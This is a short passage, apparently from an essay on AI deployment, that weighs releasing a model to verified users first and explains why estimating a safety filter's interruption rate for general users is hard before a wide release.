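A company could instead release a model to verified users first, which would give some defenders access without giving it to every attacker. But verified specialists make unusual requests, so the company would learn little from their conversations about how often a filter would interrupt everyone else. To estimate that before a general release, it would have to run stored conversations from older models through the new one. The estimate might be wrong because people may ask a stronger model for different things.
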